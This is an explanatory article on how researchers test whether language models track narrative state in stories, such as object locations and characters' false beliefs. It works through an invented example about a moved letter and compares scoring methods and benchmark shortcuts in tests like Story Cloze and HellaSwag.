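# Whether language models track narrative state across long passages, and how such tests are scored

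## What a reader has to keep track of in a story

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use them to summarise, discuss and write stories, some as long as novels. Doing this well seems to require tracking the narrative state, which is what is true at a given point in a story: where people and things are, what each character knows, who has said what, and how the characters feel about one another. Researchers have built many tests of whether models track it.

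> Marta put the bank's letter in the kitchen drawer and went to meet the ferry. While she was out, her brother Tomas took the letter from the drawer, read it twice and slid it behind the hall clock. Ines, their lodger, watched him from the stairs. "Promise you won't tell her," he said, and Ines promised. She and Tomas had been friends since school, and the night before they had sat up late laughing over old photographs. Now she went to her room without wishing him good night, and when he knocked with a cup of tea she answered through the closed door that she was tired. At nine Marta came in, hung up her wet coat and said she had a letter to answer.

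The simplest part of the narrative state is the facts. For example, the letter was in the drawer and is now behind the clock, and Marta was out and is now home. Some facts are never stated, so the reader has to infer them. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, give the example of someone taking a key from a box that held nothing else, which leaves the box empty.

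Characters don't always learn of a change when it happens. When Tomas moved the letter, only he and Ines knew. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that generates test stories and records facts separately from beliefs. Its characters enter and leave rooms, move objects, tell one another things privately or out loud, secretly watch an action, or miss one because they are distracted. After every action, the program records where everything is, what each person believes about it (first-order beliefs) and what each person believes about the others' beliefs (second-order beliefs). "Marta thinks the letter is in the drawer" is a first-order belief, and "Tomas thinks that Marta thinks so" is second-order. If Tomas hadn't noticed Ines on the stairs, he would have wrongly believed that nobody else knew he had moved the letter.

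The narrator never says that Marta doesn't know about the move. Readers infer it from her absence, and would reconsider if she came in and glanced at the clock. *What Characters Know*, a psychology paper on how readers judge "who knows what", uses the term projected knowledge for cases where a reader credits a character with information that, for example, only the narration has supplied. Readers are sometimes right to do this, but they would be wrong in Marta's case.

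What people have said is a record of its own, with a speaker, a content and a set of hearers. Ines's promise had one hearer. If Marta reproached her in a later chapter for making it, something would have to happen in between to explain how Marta found out. Promises also go out of date differently from locations, a difference built into the record-keeping of Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. In their system a language model writes a novel chapter by chapter and updates a structured record after each one. If s_t is the state after chapter t and Δ_t the changes that the model submits with that chapter, then

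s_t = U(s_{t−1}, Δ_t),

where U applies the changes. For each character the record holds a snapshot (location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions, physical or emotional condition), and a new snapshot replaces the old one. Completed events that may matter later go on a list that only grows. Unanswered questions, planted clues and other open obligations sit on a separate list until a chapter resolves them. By this logic the letter's new place replaces its old one, the fact that Ines promised stands for good, and whether she keeps her word remains open.

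Attitudes are the hardest to pin down. Nobody in the story says that the friendship has cooled. The only signs are a missing good night and a closed door, and a charitable reader could believe that Ines really is tired. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), a taxonomy of fifty tasks in understanding narrative, sorts questions about stories by how much good answers may differ. Questions about a location or the speaker of a line have a single right answer. Most readers tend to agree on the kind of relationship between two characters, while emotions are open to a range of defensible readings. A test can therefore mark an answer about the letter right or wrong, but an answer about Ines's feelings needs some agreement among readers to support it.

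### What psychologists say readers build

Psychologists call what a reader has in mind after following a story a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, define situation models as integrated mental representations of a described state of affairs. The term goes back to a 1983 book by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Before the 1980s, many psychologists assumed that readers mainly build and store a representation of the text itself. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, distinguish the wording of a text, the textbase (the meaning the text expresses) and the situation model, which also requires the reader's prior knowledge. For example, a reader who is told that a turtle sat on a log and that a fish swam under the log knows at once that the turtle was above the fish, though neither sentence states this.

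A set of sentences that Zwaan and Radvansky take from older memory research shows that a change in wording does not always change the situation described. In one sentence, three turtles rest on a floating log and a fish swims beneath them. Replacing "them" with "it" puts the fish beneath the log, which is the same scene. If the turtles rest beside the log instead, the same replacement changes where the fish swims.

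Zwaan and Radvansky argue that readers update the situation model clause by clause, linking each new event to earlier ones along five dimensions: time, space, causation, motivation and protagonist. An unfinished goal remains available to the reader until the character achieves it or takes up another, so Marta's wish to answer her letter should still be available several paragraphs later. They also distinguish the situation model from the schema, which is general knowledge of how a kind of event usually goes. A reader may well use a schema of what happens in restaurants to build a situation model of one particular lunch.

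None of the five dimensions specifically covers who knows what. The standard test of whether someone can track this comes from child psychology. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) uses a simplified version of a task by Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has been moved and so has a false belief about where it is. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child followed and remembers the move.

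Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain that the belief must be false because, if the marble had stayed put, anyone who knew where it was could predict where Sally would look without considering what she believed. They also point out that the task requires a child to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both places, and understand that the question is where she will look, not where she should. For that reason they treat a child's failure as weak evidence and a child's success as informative. A language model's success is harder to interpret, since its training text may well include retellings of the Sally and Anne story.

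### How a language model continues a story

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines the context window as the amount of text a model can look back on when it generates more. If a novel is longer than the window, the text outside it cannot affect the continuation unless someone supplies a summary or a way to look things up.

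For every sequence of tokens, the model gives a probability for each possible next token. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, write this as m(a | s), the probability of token a after the sequence s. To write a story, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A continuation test gives a model part of a story and examines which next words it rates as likely, chooses or writes. Suppose the story of the letter continues "She went straight to the". A tester could compare the probability of "kitchen" with that of "hall", though the formulas for this comparison have complications.

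A base model has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic notes that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to do both. If a base model is asked where Marta will look, it might continue with a second comprehension question, as a school worksheet would. Testers can avoid this problem by using an implicit test, which measures the model's probabilities or behaviour. An explicit test asks the model the question and marks its reply.

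Any score also has to be compared with chance, the score that blind guessing would earn. Chance is 50 per cent with two equally likely options and 12.5 per cent with eight, so a score of 55 per cent is barely better than guessing when there are two options but much better when there are eight.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If a model gives "kitchen" a high probability and "hall" a low one, it has favoured the correct continuation, since Marta believes the letter is in the kitchen drawer. But the model could favour "kitchen" without tracking her belief. People who come in wet from the harbour often head for the kitchen for other reasons. Letters are found in drawers more often than behind clocks, and the story mentions the drawer twice and the clock once. Most seriously, a reader who missed the letter being moved would also expect Marta to go to the kitchen.

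A model can also identify the letter's real location without tracking the story. The letter is behind the clock, which is the last place the narrator mentioned in connection with it, so a simple rule like "name the most recent place" would give the right answer. Familiar plots provide another shortcut. In fiction, hidden letters tend to be found and promises of silence tend to be broken, so a model that has learned these patterns can produce a plausible next chapter even if it has lost track of who promised what to whom.

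Readers can also answer questions about a famous book from memory. In the lecture slides *Transformers*, Wollowski (2025) introduces next-word prediction with the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, stopping just before its last word, "wife". Anyone who knows the novel can supply the word without thinking about what the sentence means. When a test's story or answers are in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination.

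An item is hard to pass in these ways when its answer depends on something only the story establishes. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) separate stories that conflict with common knowledge from stories that conflict with their own earlier details. A rainstorm during a desert holiday conflicts with what everyone knows about deserts, whereas Mary ordering a cheeseburger is incoherent only because, earlier in the story, she is described as a strict vegetarian of ten years.

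Vafa and colleagues invented a game that shows an extreme form of this difficulty. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Much of a story is like the early part of that game. "Marta put the kettle on" fits equally well whether the letter is in the drawer, behind the clock or on the fire, and a model can write many such sentences before the state of the story makes any difference.

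### What should change and what should not

A single correct continuation is weak evidence that a model tracks narrative state. Testers can get stronger evidence by altering the story and checking which answers change. A model tracks narrative state when its answers or continuations change correctly when the narrative state changes and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes.

| Version of the story | The letter is | Marta will look | Ines thinks it is | Ines towards Tomas |
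|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told | behind the clock | in the drawer | behind the clock | cool |
| Marta sees the move through the window | behind the clock | behind the clock | behind the clock | cool |
| Tomas puts the letter back after Ines is asleep | in the drawer | in the drawer | behind the clock | cool |
| Ines opens the door and they laugh over the tea | behind the clock | in the drawer | behind the clock | warm |
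| Marta becomes Helen, and the ferry a train | behind the clock | in the drawer | behind the clock | cool |

Each of the three middle versions forms a matched pair with the original, differing from it only in the detail that should change an answer. A model that always answers that Marta will go to the drawer gets four rows of that column right and the window row wrong. In the third version, Ines holds the false belief, and nothing in the story draws attention to this.

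Vafa and colleagues formalise the same idea for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street grids. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, they must allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be allowed after one sequence but not the other, though the difference may appear only many moves later. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already described similar comparisons for testing language software in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an invariance test, an edit should leave the output unchanged, and in a directional expectation test, it should change the output in a known direction. If a program rates the mood of messages to an airline, swapping one city for another should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that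 such comparisons are preferable to fixed questions because once a test is public, developers can train on it and models can memorise it. It proposes measuring how a model's spread of responses shifts when someone reframes the same task.

Fiction fits the formal version imperfectly. The rules of a board game make some moves illegal, but no rule of storytelling stops Marta from walking up to the clock to check the time and finding the letter by accident. An unlikely continuation is therefore not in itself an error, and the evidence has to come from how far the probabilities shift between versions. "Stay the same" also has to allow for small differences, because almost any rewording changes a model's probabilities a little. And someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. Changing the ferry to a train seems safe, but changing the bank's letter to a love letter might change a lot about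 Ines, even though the letter would stay in the same place.

The definition also concerns only a model's outputs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses test texts about objects going in and out of numbered boxes, and sets out two ways a model might arrive at a correct answer. It could update the state of every box as the sentences come in, or it could gather the sentences about a box only after a question names that box. Either kind of model could fill in the table above without a mistake.

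## How a continuation is scored

To find out where a model expects Marta to look for her letter, a tester could compare the probabilities of "kitchen" and "hall clock" after "She went straight to the", list both places and ask the model to choose, or let the model continue the passage and grade the result. These methods can give different results for the same model, as can different formulas for comparing the probabilities.

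### Comparing fixed continuations

A model gives probabilities for one token at a time, so the probability of a longer continuation is a product. The tester feeds in the continuation token by token, regardless of what the model would have written itself, and reads off the probability of each token. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so testers add up logarithms instead. For a story x and a continuation y made of the tokens y_1 to y_n, the summed log-probability is

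log P(y | x) = Σ_i log P(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

The sum is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more expected the continuation. To compare two continuations a and b, the tester subtracts one sum from the other, which gives the log-odds:

log-odds = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)].

With logarithms to base 2, log-odds of +1 mean that a is twice as probable as b, +2 that it is four times as probable, and −1 that it is half as probable. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds to compare the place where an object started with the place where it ended up. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses a threshold of zero to score such log-odds as right or wrong. Positive log-odds, which favour the starting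 place, count as correct if the character did not see the move, and zero or negative log-odds count as correct if she did.

Some questions about a story, such as how warmly Ines feels towards Tomas, have a range of defensible answers. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) measures the probability a model gives to each point on a rating scale, say from 1 to 5, and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the points and low when one point has nearly all of it. In Katz's classification tasks, entropy tended to separate ambiguous items from easier ones. Katz did not test stories, but the method would at least let a tester see whether a model's probabilities are spread out where readers disagree.

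### Length, common words and rival wordings

Summed log-probability favours short continuations, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. To take some invented figures, suppose that after Marta's story a model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.20, "hall" 0.25, and "clock" 0.40 once "hall" is in place. Then "hall clock" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, and "kitchen" wins by two to one. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-probability:

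(1/n) Σ_i log P(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shape a model's answers, writes this as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The score for "kitchen" is still 0.20, but "hall clock" now gets the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32, and wins, although the model hasn't changed. The second word of a familiar phrase is often easy to predict, so averaging can favour long phrases, as summing favours short ones.

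Some testers divide the score by the number of characters or bytes, so that the divisor doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. But *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) audited *HellaSwag*, a widely used test in which a model picks the right continuation of a short passage, and found that total, per-token and per-byte scores all still correlated with answer length.

Common words also have an advantage. "Kitchen" is more likely than "hall clock" in almost any English story, whatever has happened to the letter. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test that controls for word rarity, warns that a sentence's log-probability can reflect its naturalness, its length and how expected its words are, as well as its grammaticality. One correction, which *BLiMP-RO* (2026) applies to Romanian grammar, is to subtract the log-probability calculated from the words' general frequency alone, then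 divide the result by the number of tokens.

A subtler distortion arises because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't listed. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle", another of the options. In Marta's case, "kitchen" shares probability with "drawer", "dresser" and "place where she had left it", which all reflect the same belief.

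Holtzman and colleagues proposed subtracting the log-probability that the continuation has without the story:

log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_0),

where x_0 is a short neutral text such as "because" or "the answer is:". The result, a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the story has raised the probability of the continuation. With the largest GPT-3 model, this score chose the right ending of a short story 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.1 per cent for length-normalised and 79.3 per cent for summed log-probability. On *HellaSwag* the order was different: 53.5 per cent for the corrected score, 77.2 for the length-normalised one and 57.6 for the sum. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers in *HellaSwag* are strange in themselves, whatever passage comes before them. If so, a correction that discounts how natural a continuation sounds also discards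 useful evidence.

The correction removes the advantage of common words, but it has a further weakness in tests of narrative state because it favours unusual objects that the story happens to mention. Suppose the story raises the probability of "kitchen" from 0.05 to 0.20 and that of "hall clock" from 0.001 to 0.10. The corrected score favours "hall clock" because its probability rises a hundredfold, while that of "kitchen" rises only fourfold. But almost any story that mentions a hall clock will make those words far more probable than they are in a neutral text.

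Rival wordings don't always matter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that they cannot change the answer if

1 − (total probability of the options) < P(best option) − P(second-best option).

For instance, if the two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, all other texts together have 0.10. Even if all of those texts were other wordings of the second option, that option's total would be only 0.45. In the invented example about Marta, the options differ by 0.10 and add up to 0.30, which leaves 0.70 for all other texts. Counting other wordings could therefore have changed which option scored higher.

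### What recent work recommends

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, prescribed the PMI correction for some tests, division by characters for others and no correction for the rest. Later work gives reason to doubt that any of these formulas is enough. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) used machine translation to train an English and a Spanish model on the same documents, so that both should have learned the same facts. On a set of easy science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points with summed log-probability, 5.9 with division by characters, 8.0 with division by tokens and 4.4 with the PMI correction. The two models scored the same when they had to write out their answers.

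Janeiro and colleagues then changed only the wording of the options. Replacing each right answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points, depending on model size, and doing the same to the distractors lowered it by about 12 or 13. Some of this change was inevitable because the best of several wordings can't score lower than the original. They therefore recommend paraphrasing every option and scoring each by its best wording. In a comparison with prompts in each model's own language, this cut the gap on the easy science questions from 2.3 points to 0.3 for the smallest models. A story test could do the same with "kitchen" and "drawer", as long as no paraphrase reveals more than the others about what has happened.

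In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared whole set-ups, varying eight choices such as the score, the prompt and how the options are presented. They found that two of these set-ups ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. For models with two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and measuring the probability of the right answer, divided by its length in characters. They also recommend using several prompts and five solved examples. With three models of seven to nine billion parameters, simple accuracy and listing the options in the prompt became more informative, while the PMI correction became worse at distinguishing a model's performance from chance. The researchers judged set-ups by whether scores rose during training, stood clear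 of chance and ranked models consistently, but a test could meet all three criteria and still measure something other than tracking.

The choice of formula also affects individual answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only about 58 to 63 per cent of the time. The study used the PMI correction as its main rule, a choice made in advance and not based on which rule gave the best results. Researchers running story tests could sensibly choose their main formula in advance too, and also report the results from the others.

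### Comparing two versions of the story

The corrections above are all attempts to estimate how probable a continuation would be regardless of the story. A matched pair gives a better baseline because the tester can compare two versions of the same story.

In an invented example, someone moves a letter from a desk to the stove. In one version the letter's owner is absent, and in the other she watches. Both versions end with her looking for the letter, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to "desk" and "stove" as the next word. The right answer is "desk" if she was absent and "stove" if she watched.

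| | Owner absent: desk / stove | Log2-odds | Owner watches: desk / stove | Log2-odds | Accuracy | Difference in log2-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 / 0.15 | +1 | 0.20 / 0.10 | +1 | 50% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 / 0.10 | +2 | 0.20 / 0.10 | +1 | 50% | +1 |

Both models favour "desk" in both versions, so each is right once and wrong once. Model 1 makes "desk" twice as probable as "stove" whether the owner was absent or watching. Model 2 makes it four times as probable when she was absent and twice as probable when she watched. Only Model 2's probabilities depend on what she saw, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

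The difference works because it cancels a fixed preference for one word. Let b be that preference, in log-odds, and let e be the part that depends on what happened in the story. Then

log-odds(absent) = b + e(absent)
log-odds(watches) = b + e(watches)
difference = e(absent) − e(watches).

b cancels whether it comes from the frequency of the word "desk" or from its having fewer synonyms, as long as it is the same in both versions. The PMI correction would also cancel, because it would subtract the same amount from each line.

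Comparing the probability of a single word across the two versions is not enough, because it can change for reasons unrelated to what the owner saw. For Model 1, "desk" falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when the owner watches, but "stove" falls in the same proportion, presumably because the second version makes other words more probable. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by testing two target sentences in two contexts. Each target has to be more probable in the context it fits, and a model that ignores the contexts scores 50 per cent. Both invented models would score 50 per cent by this rule, Model 1 because "stove" becomes less probable in the version it fits, and Model 2 because its probabilities don't change. The difference in log-odds does separate the two models, since it compares the words with each other before it compares the versions.

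Holtzman and colleagues provide some evidence that holding the continuation fixed removes the distortions. They reversed questions such as why a bar closed, so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. For each model, summed, length-normalised and PMI-corrected scores then gave identical accuracy. In one example, changing the answer from "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered its log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either time.

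Research on grammar also supports comparing scores within pairs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) reports that models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80 per cent of matched pairs, but that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily across the full set. A log-probability of −12 is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether a continuation fits its story.

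A model's log-odds can differ between the two versions even when one of its answers is wrong. Model 2 still favours the desk by two to one after the owner has watched the move, so it responds to the change but gets the second version wrong. Tracking, as defined earlier, requires the answer to change correctly, and a test should report both the difference in log-odds and whether the answers are correct. Taking the difference also cancels only the effects that the two versions share. If one version mentions the stove an extra time, that mention still affects the result. A single pair can also shift by accident, so Trott and colleagues check whether a character's knowledge shifts the log-odds systematically across 192 passages, and they count correct answers separately.

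### Perplexity and long passages

Testers often summarise how well a model predicts a whole text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log P(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})),

where log is the natural logarithm. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The formula contains the length-normalised log-probability, so perplexity ranks continuations in the same way, with lower values better.

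Averaging is a serious drawback in a long text because one word barely changes the score. Suppose that in a 2,000-token chapter Marta goes straight to the hall clock for her letter, and that "hall" is about 55 times less probable than "kitchen" at that point. The natural logarithm of its probability is lower by about 4, so the average changes by 4/2,000 = 0.002 and perplexity rises by only 0.2 per cent. Swapping a few adjectives elsewhere in the chapter could easily have a larger effect.

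*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a wide class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. The result concerns models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model can confidently copy every opening stretch of some endless string, then at great enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on perplexity. The paper illustrates this with a long row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the row grew, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. A tester checking whether a model tracks where Marta thinks the letter is should therefore score the few words that depend on her belief, not the whole chapter.

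Very short texts cause the opposite problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable models' short stories were and found that a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored as extremely surprising, because a model has no context to predict from at the start of a text. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over the story's own tokens.

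### Choosing among printed options

The scoring methods described so far require a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, ranks answers by log-probability for open models but has closed models write their answers. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, asks GPT-5 to choose between two sentences labelled A and B. It assigns the labels at random because models can favour a label regardless of what it stands for.

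Asking a model to choose a continuation can give a different result from reading the probabilities it assigns to each one. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models generally did worse when asked questions about language than when their probabilities were measured directly. They concluded that a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Ivanova and colleagues found the same in nearly all of their comparisons, and some of their models gave the same reply to every item. These results are from older and smaller models. Qian and colleagues found that the options that models printed became more informative as model size increased, so the problem is probably smaller for the strongest models of 2026.

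Printing the answer options in the prompt reduces competition between wordings, because the model can see which words it can choose from. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that for instruction-tuned models given two solved examples, such competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of answers. For some base models, though, printing the options lowered accuracy. Where it helped, adding the PMI correction generally made the results worse.

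The options also contain hints. If the prompt lists "in the kitchen drawer" and "behind the hall clock", a model that had lost track of the drawer can recover it from the list, which also shows that the question is about these two places. The wording of the options can even reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 93 per cent on *GoldenSwag*, a cleaned-up subset of *HellaSwag*, and 41 per cent on a harder test where chance is 10 per cent. A model that also sees the question may not use these hints, but its score doesn't show whether it did.

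### Grading what a model writes

Free writing avoids these hints and comes closest to how people use models for fiction. The tester can have the model take the most probable token at every step, which gives a single text, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. For stories, several randomly drawn continuations are more informative, because a single one might send Marta to the right place by luck. However, all of them may leave out the letter, and then there is nothing to grade.

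The simplest grader is a rule, such as counting an answer as correct only if it matches "the kitchen drawer" exactly. This rule rejects "the drawer by the sink", even when that means the same drawer. A looser rule that searches for "kitchen" accepts a chapter in which Marta walks through the kitchen on her way to the clock. After Janeiro and colleagues widened the list of accepted answers for two general-knowledge tests and improved the prompts, a 2.2-point gap between their smallest English and Spanish models almost disappeared on one of the tests.

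A second language model can act as judge and allow for different wordings. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading answers to mathematics problems, measuring each method's agreement with the true grades by Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Multiple-choice results reached only 0.26. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, reached 0.72 when it judged correctness without a reference and 0.98 when it only checked whether the answer matched one. With a reference, a model hundreds of times smaller reached 0.97.

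This method should suit the question "Where will Marta look?" well, because it has a reference answer. A whole chapter doesn't have one, so the nearest equivalent would be to write down beforehand that Marta doesn't know about the move, and ask the judge only whether the chapter conflicts with that fact. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and the judge would still have to tell whether Marta goes to the clock for the time or for the letter. But a judge that isn't given the fact has to track the story itself, and might miss the same change the writer missed.

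Model judges also have biases. Janeiro and colleagues list studies in which they favoured long answers, particular styles, answers in a certain position and their own writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed pairs of short stories to judges with seven billion parameters, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The training that turns a base model into an assistant made these judges more sensitive to length and order.

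Before trusting any verdict, they also checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in scrambled order. All of the judges passed when asked which text was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative, and one picked the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Larger judges may well do better, but the check is easy to run on any of them. For narrative state, the tester could take a consistent chapter, change one sentence so that Marta goes straight to the clock for her letter, and see whether the judge detects the error.

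## Shortcuts that can pass a test, and the controls against them

A scoring formula shows which continuation a model prefers, but not why. In the Story Cloze Test, the reason can have nothing to do with the story. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh et al., 2016) introduced it as a test of everyday knowledge. A system gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. The right ending is that she is charmed and gives him a second chance, and the wrong one is that John is happy she rejected him.

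The designers had the same person write both endings of a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and sound sensible when read alone. The designers also tried nine simple methods, all of which scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### The style of an ending

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4 per cent with a program that received only the endings, 2.3 points below the best published result at the time. The program was a simple classifier that gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. Its features were the number of words, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and every run of four characters. It was right 64.5 per cent of the time when it judged each ending separately. Because exactly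 one ending of each pair is right, the researchers reversed the label with the lower confidence whenever both endings got the same label, which raised the score to 72.4 per cent.

The clues were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates", while right endings had more exclamation marks. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that people write differently when they are asked to write something incoherent.

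They also trained a small language model on about 100,000 stories. It scored only 55 per cent when it chose the ending that was more probable after the story. Dividing that probability by the ending's probability without the story, which is the idea behind the PMI correction, raised the score to 67.7 per cent. Even with this correction and the whole story, the model scored lower than the classifier that was not given the story.

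The classifier had the advantage of learning from 3,366 endings already labelled right or wrong. A language model without such examples has no direct way to learn which style goes with which label, though it may still find cheerful endings more probable. A score of 72 per cent on this test is therefore hard to interpret, and testers should compare it with both chance and the score a classifier can get from the endings alone. Some later tests of chapter prediction avoid the problem by taking the wrong continuations from the same book, so the same author wrote all the options for the same purpose.

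### Distractors selected to fool a model

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove stylistic clues automatically with a method called adversarial filtering. Their test has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The right ending usually comes from the video's real captions, and a language model wrote up to 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. To choose among these, the researchers split the questions at random into two parts. They trained classifiers on the first part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones by style. In the second part, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted with others that the classifiers misclassified. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than guessing.

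People then checked the questions. Human accuracy was 88 per cent, and the models of the time scored below 60. BERT, a stronger language model released the same year, soon reached 86.7 per cent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found out how by training BERT on altered versions of the questions. It still scored 74.8 per cent with the context removed, and 60.4 per cent when the words of every ending were also shuffled. Chance is 25 per cent.

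The filtering had removed only the clues that its own classifiers could detect. When the researchers repeated it with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the old generator's endings never fell below about 75 per cent, because it could still recognise the generator's text. With endings from GPT, a newer generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The researchers built *HellaSwag* using GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6 per cent on this test and BERT scored 47.3 per cent.

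Later models picked up on clues that BERT had missed. The audit *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* used a language model to label the flaws in about 10,000 *HellaSwag* questions. About 85 per cent had a wrong option containing an utterly implausible phrase, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Grammatical errors or typos appeared in the wrong options of 69 per cent of questions, but in only 24 per cent of right answers. When the auditors removed the context, an average of 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time with the context and 62 per cent without it.

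The audit shows that questions with only one sensible ending cannot distinguish a model that follows the context from one that ignores it, because both will choose that ending. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of tracking. The auditors go a little too far in inferring that the context does not play a decisive role in most questions, since a model could still be using the context to answer them.

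Single-word answers seem safer. The same audit tested Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, on *Winogrande*, which offers two single-word options per question. Without the context, its accuracy fell from 58.9 per cent to 49.8, about chance. On *HellaSwag* it still scored 64.6 per cent without the context, down from 79.2. Single words such as "desk" and "stove" leave little room for stylistic clues, though one may still be more common than the other.

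Removing the context can also flag sound questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) has three strong models answer each question from its options alone and takes a majority vote. Questions that models could answer this way were much easier for models in the full test. But when the researchers also considered how the models had found the answer, the questions flagged as having shortcuts were slightly harder than the rest. Success without the context is a good reason to inspect a question, but the models may have reasoned sensibly about the options.

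In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) look for the opposite fault, questions that a competent model gets wrong. They replace every distractor with the name of an unrelated city, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still fail, a person checks whether the question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. For Marta's letter, the options would be "in the kitchen drawer" and three cities. If a model chose a city, the tester would have reason to reread the story, although the odd format might also have caused the error.

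### Objects that never changed

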